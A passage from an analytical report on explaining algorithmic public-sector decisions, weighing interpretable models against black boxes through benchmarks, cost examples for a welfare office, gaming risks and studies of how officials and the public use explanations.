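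Differences between models were larger. The two explanations in a pair differed in length by an average of 74 words for Qwen3 32B but under 13 for LLaMA 3.3 70B. Some of Qwen's very short explanations may have resulted from Veldanda capping the length of responses and removing any working notes before counting the words. Telling two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain equally well to everyone, did not significantly narrow the gaps in length or tone.

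If an agency's letters have such gaps, some applicants will have fewer stated reasons to challenge than others, which weakens accountability even when the decisions are fair. A regulator could test for this without access to the model by submitting matched applications and comparing the replies.

The models in Veldanda's study were explaining decisions they had not made. The same would happen if an agency scored applications with one model and had a language model write the letters from only the applicant's file and the result. The letter might sound convincing, but its reasons would have no connection to the score. Günther and colleagues class explanations invented without looking at the model as trivial, because they rule out no possible model. The agency could avoid this by having the language model describe a calculation taken from the scoring model, such as the applicant's points, and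 by checking each letter against that calculation before sending it.

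## What explanation costs in performance

An agency can avoid most of the problems with post-hoc explanations by using a model that people can read directly. Agencies and suppliers often object to providing explanations. They may be concerned that an interpretable model could predict less well than a complex one, that producing explanations takes staff time and money, or that people who learn how a model works could game it. These problems do not always occur together. For example, a points table may lose some accuracy but takes almost no effort to explain. Preparing a confidential file for a regulator takes effort but does not help people game the model.

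### The dispute over accuracy

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). She calls it "a myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data form a table with meaningful columns. On data from a Florida county, for example, three short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, the risk score in the Loomis case. Rudin expects such results because many different models usually fit a dataset about equally well, and a large set of good models is likely to include a simple one.

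*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites earlier work by Hand, who found that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a widely used collection of datasets. Whether the remaining difference matters depends on what the model is used for.

The philosopher Alex John London took the opposite view for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He thinks regulators should ask for proof that a system is accurate and reliable in a specified use, and should not insist on an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still do not fully know why lithium steadies mood. They were justified because experience and trials showed that the drugs worked. Other treatments had a convincing theory behind them but harmed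 patients.

This argument depends on someone finding out whether the model was right. A biopsy eventually shows whether a scan model was right about a tumour, but a welfare office that investigates only flagged claims never learns which errors it missed. A regulator enforcing a ban on proxies also needs to know whether a model used forbidden grounds, a question that drug trials don't have to answer. Rudin and London also disagree less than they seem to. If an interpretable model is just as accurate, London's argument gives no reason to prefer a black box, so their disagreement depends largely on how often interpretable models are as accurate.

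### A test on public policy data

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, measured both accuracy and understanding on two policy problems. One was to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese pupils would fail their final year, so that schools could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which of 21,613 houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide where to inspect. In both cases, they assumed there were resources for only a quarter of the pupils or houses. They trained three types of black-box model and four types of interpretable model.

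| | Best black box | Best interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils: accuracy | 89% | 88% |
| Pupils: precision in the top quarter | 77% | 77% |
| Houses: accuracy | 89% | 88% |
| Houses: precision in the top quarter | 85% | 78% |

The interpretable model is about one percentage point less accurate overall, but inspectors with time for 5,400 houses would pick about 380 fewer of the right ones if they used it. Amarasinghe and colleagues recommend choosing models by their precision among the cases that staff can handle, because the model with the best overall accuracy may not be the most precise on those cases.

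Bell and colleagues then asked 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property to use the models. Each participant saw one black box and one interpretable model, predicted the output for a case and named the most important input. The participants did no better with the interpretable models and found them more confusing. However, the black box in this part of the study was a random forest, whose precision on houses was 78%, the same as the decision tree's. No participant saw XGBoost, the model that reached 85%, which combines a long series of small decision trees. The study therefore does not show whether people can understand the model that gains the extra seven points. It also did not test whether people could find a proxy, which is a different task from predicting one output.

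### What newer benchmarks show

Two datasets are too few to settle the matter. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark that compares models on 51 real tabular datasets, hand-picked from 1,053. Its strongest interpretable entry is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), the type of model Amsterdam used in its welfare pilot. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the EBM's accuracy as comparable to that of black-box models such as XGBoost.

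The main alternatives to interpretable models are boosted trees such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones. A newer alternative is the pretrained table model, which is trained on huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones. It makes a prediction by reading an agency's past cases together with the new case, without further training. Its makers can publish its weights, but the weights contain no rule for the agency's task that a regulator could read.

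The benchmark reports an Elo rating, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means that a model should win ten comparisons for each one it loses. It also reports how far each model is from the best result on each dataset:

improvability = (model's error − lowest error) / model's error × 100%

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists the ratings of 99 entries in a report dated 31 October 2026. "Tuned" here means the testers tried many settings and combined the best versions.

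| Model | Type | Elo | Average improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Pretrained | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Pretrained | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| LightGBM, tuned | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| CatBoost, tuned | Boosted trees | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| CatBoost, standard settings | Boosted trees | 1,361 | 17.6% |
| EBM, tuned | Interpretable | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| XGBoost, standard settings | Boosted trees | 1,209 | 20.8% |
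| EBM, standard settings | Interpretable | 1,192 | 22.2% |
| Linear model, tuned | Interpretable | 988 | 33.8% |

By these ratings, tuned LightGBM should beat a tuned EBM on about seven datasets in ten, but on a dataset where both models had their average improvability, the EBM's error would be only about 4% larger. With standard settings, the EBM rates about the same as XGBoost but well below CatBoost, which rates higher untuned than the EBM does tuned. An agency without specialists to tune its models would therefore still lose some accuracy by choosing the EBM. Tuning improves the EBM a little but makes it harder to read, because the tuned model averages several versions.

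By the same calculation, the tuned EBM's error is about 20% larger than that of the best pretrained model, which should win 98 comparisons in 100. Rudin's claim therefore holds up fairly well against the boosted trees that were standard when she wrote, but less well against the models of 2026. The top-ranked models also change quickly. In the September technical report *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a slower "thinking" version of that model ranked first. Other pretrained models lead Cheng and colleagues' later list, which does not include that version.

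Averages hide large differences between tasks, but Erickson and colleagues give results for each dataset. The table below uses the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case, such as a borrower who defaulted, above a randomly chosen negative one.

| Prediction | EBM | Best boosted trees | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default on a credit card | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.745 |
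| Diabetes | 0.840 | 0.837 | 0.831 |
| Repayment of a home equity loan | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.786 |
| Use of a coupon offered in a car | 0.807 | 0.845 | 0.735 |

Credit risk is probably the closest of these to benefit errors. The best pretrained model in that comparison scored 0.788 on credit card defaults, only 0.004 more than the EBM. For house prices in Miami, however, the EBM's typical error was 23% larger than LightGBM's. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports similarly mixed results from a study of nearly 100 datasets. On almost 70% of them, a more explainable model could replace a black box without losing accuracy.

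An agency cannot easily tell beforehand which group its own data belong to. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) did best overall. But for yes-or-no predictions, the other methods had no stable ranking, and features of the data such as size or class balance did not reliably predict which would perform best. So the agency has to try both kinds of model on its own cases.

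TabArena also leaves out tasks in which the order of events matters, whereas a public agency always trains on past cases and predicts future ones. BeyondArena, a larger benchmark, includes such tasks, but Cheng and colleagues' tables give no results for EBMs on it. On BeyondArena's 98 classification datasets, the linear model's average improvability was 31.0%, compared with 20.6% for CatBoost and 9.7% for the best pretrained model.

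A Danish study, *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues, 2024), is closer to a real public service. It used national records to predict which students would complete their degrees. The current ranking by school grades had an AUC of at most 64.6%. Logistic regression, which is interpretable, and boosted trees both reached 68.5%. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, reached 69.6%.

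In a simulated 10% cut in admissions, choosing students by logistic regression instead of the current rankings would raise government revenue by an estimated $86 million a year. The transformer would produce 136 more graduates than logistic regression and another $31 million a year. Logistic regression, the interpretable model, therefore delivers nearly three quarters of the transformer's estimated revenue gain, but the difference of 1.1 points in AUC is still worth a lot of money across a whole country.

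### Images, free text and language models

Interpretable models work well for tables because each column has a meaning, whereas a single X-ray pixel means nothing by itself, so nobody can write a useful points table for pixels. Rudin and colleagues have built image models that show which patches of the training images support a label. A doctor can see which patches the model compared, but not fully why it rated them as similar. For breast screening, the realistic choice is therefore between a complex model with good evidence of its accuracy and no model at all. London's argument is strongest here because later tests reveal many of the mistakes.

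An agency could use a language model to extract a few facts from an applicant's letter, such as the stated income and the date of a move, and then calculate the score from those facts with a points table. An official can check each fact against the letter but cannot see how the model extracted it. The score leaves out any other information in the letter.

There is no interpretable model of similar ability to replace a language model that recommends decisions directly. If the agency insisted on an interpretable model, it would give up most of what the system can do, and it would have to ask whether it needs that ability to select benefit claims for checking.

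### Fifteen errors in a thousand checks

Suppose the welfare office tries an interpretable model on the same 10,000 applications, with the same staff. It finds 285 serious errors instead of 300.

| | Complex model | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors found | 300 | 285 |
| Serious errors missed | 200 | 215 |
| Correct applicants investigated | 700 | 715 |
| Precision | 30% | 28.5% |
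| Recall | 60% | 57% |

Fifteen more errors go unnoticed, and fifteen more people face a needless investigation. A regulator should first ask whether the gap is real. A model with a true precision of 30% would find between about 270 and 330 errors in most years by chance alone, so one year's results could not establish a difference of 15.

The regulator should also ask what causes the gap between the two models. The complex model adds 0.10 to the score for a foreign passport, which the ban on using national origin does not allow. If that input helps it find ten of its 300 errors, a lawful complex model would find 290, only five more than the interpretable model. The ban would account for the other ten errors in the gap. Bell and colleagues similarly left postcodes out of their housing models, partly because postcodes correlate strongly with race.

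The office can also make up the loss by adding staff to check more applicants. If one in six of the applicants just below the threshold has made a serious error, the office would find the missing 15 with 90 more checks, but it would also investigate 75 more applicants who had made no serious error.

The office may be able to choose between the models by applying its minimum standards, without weighing explanation against precision. The interpretable model's precision of 28.5% meets the standard, which requires more than 25%. If that model also keeps the error rates of home-born and foreign-born applicants close together, the office can show that it meets all three of its standards, compared with only two if it uses the complex model. If the interpretable model finds 250 errors or fewer, however, it fails the precision standard and the choice is reversed.

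When both models pass the tests that anyone can run, the regulator has to compare a known loss with a possible fault. Suppose that a missed error costs the public €2,000 and a needless investigation costs the applicant €300 in time and worry. The interpretable model then costs 15 × €2,300, or €34,500 a year. The possible fault is the passport input, which put 90 correct applicants under investigation in the earlier example. If the harm to each of them is worth €1,000, finding and removing it would prevent harm worth €90,000 a year. The interpretable model is the better choice if

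chance that the fault exists × chance that other tests would miss it × €90,000 > €34,500

The product of the two chances must exceed about 38%.

| Situation | Expected benefit | Cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault has a 50% chance; other tests would miss it | €45,000 | €34,500 | Interpretable |
| Fault has a 50% chance; other tests would catch it four times in five | €9,000 | €34,500 | Complex |
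| Fault is certain and other tests would miss it, but the interpretable model finds only 260 errors | €90,000 | €92,000 | Complex, narrowly |

Whether an interpretable model is worth a loss of accuracy depends at least as much on how good the other tests are as on the size of the loss. Swapping a foreign passport for a domestic one may expose this fault without an interpretable model, but it is much less likely to expose a proxy made up of several harmless-looking inputs. An interpretable model also helps only if somebody reads it, and for years nobody read OXREC's code.

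These prices are invented, and the price of unlawful treatment is the most doubtful. A regulator cannot let an office keep using a forbidden characteristic because doing so saves money. The calculation can help decide how thoroughly to look for a possible breach, but not whether to tolerate an actual one. In *Disciplining deliberation*, Fazelpour argues more generally that a formal trade-off between accuracy and interpretability does not directly imply a conflict between the values behind them. The welfare office wants correct payments and lawful treatment, and precision does not fully measure either.

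### Time and money

Beaudouin and colleagues identify seven kinds of cost in explaining a system, and say that an explanation is worthwhile for society only if its total benefits exceed its costs. Official estimates are fairly low. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission put the cost of compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. It expected the organisation using the system to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. These figures cover all the duties in the proposal, so explanation alone should cost less. But the Commission made these estimates before legislators added the fundamental rights assessment and the individual right to an explanation.

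Computing time matters little to an office that retrains its model twice a year. Erickson and colleagues report that a thorough search for the best EBM takes about 22 minutes per thousand rows of data, compared with seven for LightGBM. Billa and colleagues found that a method that searches for the smallest good decision tree takes around a hundred times as long as an ordinary tree-building method, but they capped every method at five minutes.

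The staff time spent on explanations could cause the office to miss more errors than using a simpler, less accurate model would. If an official needs 15 minutes to prepare and check an explanation for each of the 1,000 flagged applicants, the office spends 250 hours. That is enough time for 125 two-hour investigations, which would find about 21 errors if one in six of the applicants investigated had made one. If the simpler model is a points table, software can print each applicant's sum and the official has little to add, so the time saved may outweigh the lost accuracy.

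Human oversight can cost even more. Nielsen and colleagues estimate that algorithmic admissions cost $16.6 million a year to run, of which $15.6 million comes from people overriding the model and making worse choices. Better explanations might raise or lower this cost of keeping officials in charge.

In *Think About the Stakeholders First!*, Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich (2022) argue that the people who build the systems should bear these costs, because they can supply transparency more cheaply than policymakers or affected people can. They consider the bare minimum of transparency "trivially easy" for most developers to provide. That is plausible for a list of inputs or a standard feature attribution, but less so for evidence that an explanation is faithful, or for a history of the training data that nobody kept at the time.

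### Gaming

DWP and the Dutch State both gave the risk of people gaming the system as a reason for secrecy. Whether disclosure helps cheats depends on whether they can fake the inputs or can change them only by really changing their situation or conduct.

A claimant who learns that the welfare office's points table adds points when declared income doesn't match the tax record can avoid them by declaring the right income, which is what the office wants. A recent change of address is easier to hide, because a claimant can delay registering a move or use a relative's address. Nobody can change the number of earlier claims, so disclosing that input is harmless. A single input can also allow both honest correction and evasion. For example, a claimant could make the declared income match the tax record by moving to undeclared cash work.

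Knowing the threshold can help a dishonest applicant more than knowing the inputs. An income mismatch alone is worth four points, one short of an investigation, so an applicant who hides income but has not moved or claimed before would know from the published table that nobody will check. The office could publish the inputs and keep the exact weights and threshold confidential. It could also check some unflagged applications at random, so that applicants with low scores might still be investigated. It needs to do these checks anyway to measure its error rates.

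Good evidence of gaming comes from Colombia, which used a poverty score with a fixed formula to decide who qualified for social programmes. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found that scores began to bunch just on the eligible side of the threshold around the time local officials received the formula. The bunching was stronger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians and officials, not just households, were changing the answers. Keeping the formula secret from the public would not have prevented this. Camacho and Conover detected it by comparing the distribution of scores with the threshold, and an audit office anywhere could do the same.

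The designers of Denmark's admissions system left out which programmes a student applied to and in what order, so that applicants would have no reason to misstate their preferences. Nielsen and colleagues found that including this information would raise the best AUC from 69.6% to 70.5%. Leaving out this easily manipulated input would therefore lower the AUC by less than one percentage point. This comparison does not measure how often gaming happens.

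None of these risks is a reason to keep a model from a regulator, who is not applying for the benefit.

### Between full disclosure and none

Publishing an interpretable model gives the regulator, the courts and the applicant the most information. The office accepts some gaming and loses some accuracy, which may be negligible for credit risk and considerable for house prices. Rudin suggests that organisations that introduce a black box be required to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would be a modest duty, and the regulator could use the report to see whether the models differ by 15 errors or 150. *General Pitfalls* likewise advises developers to start with simple models and measure how much each increase in complexity improves performance.

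An office could instead keep the complex model and test its results thoroughly. It would compare error rates between groups, change suspicious inputs to see whether the score changes, and repeat the tests as conditions change. In principle it would still find the 300 errors, but testing also takes staff time. If the office spends 100 of its 1,000 checks on randomly chosen applications, it will find about five errors among them. To make room, it drops the 100 lowest-ranked flags, which would have revealed about 17 errors if one in six contained one. The net loss of about 12 errors found is almost as large as the loss from using the interpretable model, although that model needs some random checks as well. The office also cannot rule out a proxy that nobody thought to test, and an applicant learns only what a rerun of her own case can show.

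Giving the regulator confidential access addresses concerns about trade secrets and gaming, much as a judge can inspect secret material in private. It does not make a complex model readable, so it works best with an interpretable model whose exact weights stay unpublished. But the public loses the chance to find faults that the regulator misses. In the OXREC case, a law professor who could see the inputs pointed to a likely proxy years before the inspectors did. Applicants also have to trust a regulator that may have neither the staff nor the skills to use its access.

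The remaining option, using no model, gives up the most performance. Checking 1,000 applications at random would find about 50 errors, 235 fewer than the interpretable model would find. The office would more likely go back to having caseworkers choose which applications to check, but their reasons cannot be inspected either, and in Amsterdam they showed biases of their own. In the Danish estimates, using no model would cost $86 million a year, compared with $31 million for choosing the simple model. Using no model is still the right choice if no interpretable model meets the minimum standards and the office has no reliable way to find out when a complex one is wrong.

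## What studies of officials and the public show

Explaining a decision is worthwhile only if somebody can use the explanation. Many rules on automated decisions assume that officials who understand a model's output will catch its errors, and that the people affected will understand enough to contest any the officials miss. Researchers have tested the first assumption much more often than the second, with mostly discouraging results.

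### Apartments with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known early result, from four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions, but only some saw how the model calculated them, for example by adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The model used two inputs for some people and eight for others.

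People who saw the two-input calculation were much better at guessing what the model would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have made them more accurate. To test whether people noticed mistakes, the researchers included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model priced it too high because it did not account for the unusual ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the calculation corrected this price less than people who could not.

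The researchers suspected that the extra figures distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw the calculation no longer did worse. In the fourth, a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms helped people correct the price, and again there was no significant difference between the two groups. A welfare office could use both methods by asking the official for her own view of an application before showing her the score, and by warning her when an applicant is unlike the people in the training data.

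The model's weights seem to have distracted the participants but were useful to the researchers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues explain that they designed the odd apartments by reading the weights and seeing that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, which would have been harder with a black box. They knew the model well and, like an auditor, were looking for a weakness. Their results are a reason not to show a model's workings to every busy official by default, but they don't justify withholding them from a regulator.

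### Experiments with professionals

Amarasinghe and colleagues object that most user tests of explanation methods rely on online volunteers. One of the largest exceptions is *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study of 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. About a third had no AI, a third had a model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a model that used both and strongly favoured men.

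Participants with either model saw a LIME-based grade for every characteristic, so they could see when someone gained points for being a man. The researchers also warned the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. Yet the professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women, but with the discriminatory model their choices were biased against women and Italians.

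They did not follow either model closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, because their pay depended on how well their chosen applicants performed. The pay scheme may also help explain why they tolerated the discrimination, since they lost nothing by it. In later interviews, some said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to overrule AI. Everyone who had a model also had explanations, so the experiment could not show whether explanations made matters better or worse, but seeing a forbidden ground on the screen was not enough to make people reject it.

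Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, separated the effect of explanations from that of predictions. Ten British clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. They judged 65 images without the model's help, 65 with its prediction, and 65 with both its prediction and an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the scan with similar parts of scans from the training data.

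| | Average error | Confidence in own estimate (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 23.5 days | 3.18 |
| With prediction | 15.7 days | 3.33 |
| With prediction and explanation | 14.3 days | 3.39 |

The prediction had a large effect on accuracy (Cohen's *d* of 1.47, where 0.8 is conventionally large). The explanation had a small effect (0.26) that was not statistically significant, although confidence rose slightly and that rise was significant. The researchers also measured how often clinicians relied on the model when it was closer to the truth than they were, and ignored it when it was not. This share rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, but the change was not significant.

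The study had only ten participants, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The choice of statistical test made this more likely, because the researchers compared average errors using a test meant for separate groups, although the same people took part in every stage. Clinicians also varied widely, which the averages don't show. Some became more accurate with explanations and others became less accurate, and nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as the clinicians' age or experience, predicted which. An agency that tested an explanation on a few enthusiastic staff could therefore get a misleading result.

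In some settings, wrong AI advice lowers people's accuracy more than correct advice raises it. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), 223 dermatologists classified 24 cases, first alone and then with AI advice. Their accuracy rose by about three percentage points when the advice was correct and fell by seven when it was wrong. The fall is an example of over-reliance, which means following a model when one's own judgement would have been better.

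Researchers disagree about whether explanations reduce over-reliance. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (2026) cites evidence that richer explanations can increase trust and over-reliance even when they are incorrect, because they encourage people to look for whatever fits the model's account. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, describes an experiment in which clinicians with explanations were better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. Eleven of the 57 studies reported that clinicians' trust matched how good the AI was, but three of those also found some over-reliance or a similar bias, especially when explanations were very reassuring or time was short, as it is for a welfare official with four minutes for each case.

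Explanations do not reliably increase trust, either. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025) cites a systematic review which found that clear, clinically relevant explanations can raise clinicians' trust, while confusing ones can lower it. The clinicians in Nicolson's study did not trust the model significantly more after seeing explanations, and by the end were less comfortable using such tools in their own practice.

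The evidence that explanations help people who handle individual cases to detect errors is weak and inconsistent. Explanations seem somewhat more likely to make people surer of their decisions, but in the one study here that isolated this effect among professionals, confidence rose by only 0.06 points on a five-point scale.

### Explaining bias instead of the score

Officials might do better with explanations designed to reveal unfairness. Daish, Dix and colleagues tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026). They asked 48 American lay people to decide whether to grant parole to people described in adapted court records. Participants decided alone, then with AI recommendations, either with or without a chart of the model's ethnic bias, in varying order. The researchers invented the recommendations and the charts, and made half the recommendations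 correct.

Overall accuracy stayed at about 60% in all three conditions, but the gap between each participant's accuracy for black and for white candidates was smallest with the charts. Daish and colleagues conclude that the explanations made decisions fairer. However, each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with AI and 32 with the charts, and a gap between two percentages tends to be larger when each is based on fewer decisions. The last column below shows the calculated average gap for an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time for both groups.

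| | Decisions per person | Average gap found | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | 27 points |
| With AI | 16 | 16.7 points | 19 points |
| With AI and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 14 points |

The unequal numbers of decisions could therefore account for the whole improvement. Daish and colleagues considered this problem and report that a simulation before the experiment found no significant effect. Still, the expected gaps are so close to the observed ones that the experiment is poor evidence that fairness explanations help. Repeating it with equal numbers of decisions would be a fairly cheap way to settle the question.

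### Ben Green's case against oversight policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world and argues that laws relying on officials to catch errors may do more harm than good if officials cannot do so reliably. Some of the policies restrict decisions made solely by machine, some stress officials' discretion to depart from a system's advice, and others require officials' involvement to be "meaningful", which usually means that they understand the system, can overrule it and consider other information too.

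Green first claims that people cannot do what these policies require. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges have often overruled risk scores, but typically to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing. Training reduces people's tendency to defer to machines but does not eliminate it. Green also cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, including one where the explanations had no basis in how the model worked. He thinks the task itself is part of the problem, because agencies adopt a model that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to judge when it is wrong.

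Green's second claim is that ineffective oversight does harm, because it makes a poor system look safe enough to use. One example is *Loomis*. Green argues that if the Wisconsin court would not accept COMPAS scores without a judge's oversight, there is little evidence to justify accepting them with it. A score that is not allowed to change any sentence also has no purpose.

Oversight policies can also shift blame to front-line staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more careful, but places more responsibility on the people who chose to buy and use the system. He supports this part of the argument with cases, and nobody seems to have measured how often oversight rules protect managers from blame.

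Green would require agencies to show in writing, before they adopt a model, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports any human oversight they plan. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the model without approval. Green says that people need access to a model's source code, training data and development history to understand how it works and to interpret tests of it. His proposal would therefore require more global explanation, because institutional oversight depends on it, while his criticism applies to explanations given to officials as they make decisions.

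#### A child protection trial

The strongest evidence against Green's first claim comes from a field experiment in a Colorado county. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly divided 4,681 children reported to child protection services into two groups. The teams deciding whom to investigate could see a risk score from 1 to 20 for one group but not the other. They did not have to follow the score, and they recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

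Children in the first group later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of possible signs of maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). The overall rate of investigation did not change, so the benefit came from investigating different families. The teams also investigated fewer low-scoring black children, although black children made up only about 4% of the sample. Grimon and Mills estimate that staff with the score did better than the model would have done alone, but this estimate depends on simulations because the county could not let the model decide.

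The workers received no explanation of why a particular score was high or low, but they knew what the model predicted, which kinds of information it used, and that it did not take account of the new allegation. Notes of their meetings suggest that having the score let them concentrate on what it left out, such as a recent change in the family. In Gaudeul's experiment, by contrast, the professionals had access to the same facts about each applicant as the models, so they had little to add except their own preferences. Staff may therefore be better able to correct a model when they have relevant information that it lacks, and they can use a short list of its inputs to identify that information.

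This is only a plausible reading, because the two studies differ in many other ways. The Colorado teams also discussed cases in groups of about five, which might have helped by itself. Green could fairly answer that the trial is the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce, and that very few agencies with an oversight policy have anything like it. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised Gaudeul's results for the European Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The Colorado trial does not contradict this, since it supports only one tool in one office and gives no reason to assume that an official's approval makes any other tool safe.

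### What affected people understand

Most research on affected people measures whether they find a system fair or trustworthy, which reveals little about whether they understand it. In *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) examined understanding more directly by explaining an Austrian algorithm to 30 people, including people whom such a system might affect. Austria's public employment agency piloted the algorithm but never put it into regular use. It sorted job-seekers into three groups by their chances of finding work. The agency would have given the middle group the usual support, given the top group less, and referred the bottom group elsewhere.

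The participants followed a fictional job-seeker, Hannah, through a flowchart accompanied by text, a conversation or interactive features. They then had to complete several tasks, such as explaining the algorithm in their own words, and discuss its use in society. The researchers looked for signs of understanding, such as whether people could apply what they had learned to a new situation or take another person's perspective. After the explanation, participants could generally discuss whether the algorithm was fair, but how detailed and well-reasoned their arguments were depended on how well they had understood it.

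The study's conditions were favourable because each person had a researcher's attention and could ask questions, whereas most applicants get a letter. Everyone in the study also received an explanation, so it cannot show how much the explanations improved understanding.

People who understand a model better do not necessarily trust it more. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the simple calculation predicted the model's output better and said they were a quarter of a point more confident in it on a five-point scale. When the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices, the gain in understanding reappeared but the difference in confidence was no longer significant. Understanding the model did not help people correct its mistake in either experiment. Asking applicants whether they trust a decision, or even whether they found the letter clear, is therefore a poor substitute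 for asking them what the letter means.

This matters to regulators because they use complaints to decide what to investigate. An explanation can help an applicant dispute a wrong record, but it is much less likely to reveal bias. The Austrian algorithm, for example, counted caring responsibilities only for women. A woman who learned that these had lowered her score would have a stronger complaint if she knew they would not have lowered a man's, but an explanation of her own result would not tell her that.

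Suppose the welfare office writes to all 700 people it wrongly flagged and mentions only their income figures. Many might reply with payslips, and the regulator would reasonably conclude that the office has a problem with income data. The 90 people among them whom the model flagged because of a foreign passport would have no reason to mention their passports. Complaints can also overrepresent people who are confident dealing with official letters. A regulator therefore has good reason to investigate a cluster of complaints, but should not assume a model is sound because few people complain.

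### Accuracy or explanation

Researchers have also asked members of the public how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation. Van der Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, describe two citizens' juries in England, each with 18 members who heard evidence and deliberated for five days. The jurors compared three imaginary AI systems. The most accurate gave no explanation, and the least accurate gave the fullest one. The jurors voted separately on diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants and deciding which offenders could join a rehabilitation programme.

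The jurors preferred accuracy in the two health scenarios, but thought explanations at least as important in those about jobs and criminal justice. Jurors who favoured accuracy mentioned the effects of a wrong decision and the efficiency of services, while those who favoured explanations thought they would help people improve their prospects and help others find and correct bias. The reason about bias is close to the argument from compliance, and it mattered more to jurors where they could more easily imagine prejudice than a medical emergency.

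*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger and colleagues, 2022) reports seven online studies with 2,475 people. Participants wanted AI to be interpretable across many uses, especially when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they tended to put accuracy first, most of all in those same situations. Support for explanations will therefore look stronger in surveys that don't mention a possible loss of accuracy.

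The answers people can choose from also affect the results. In a survey of about 4,000 people in Britain, published by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute in 2023, only 10% said that making the most accurate AI decision was more important than providing an explanation. Roughly half wanted explanations, always or in some circumstances, even if this made decisions less accurate. Another 31% said that humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them, an option that was not among the juries' three systems. The question did not specify a use for AI or include accuracy figures, so respondents did not have to consider a specific harm such as a missed stroke.

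Benefit decisions are probably closer to the juries' job and justice scenarios than to the medical ones, because an official judges the applicant and may suspect dishonesty. But the juries did not consider benefits, and people might disagree about a fraud model depending on whether they imagine themselves as claimants or taxpayers. The questions also presuppose a trade-off that may be very small for the tables of data that welfare offices use. Public opinion also cannot settle whether a model meets a legal standard, so a majority preference for accuracy would not entitle an office to use national origin.

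### Short tasks and missing regulators

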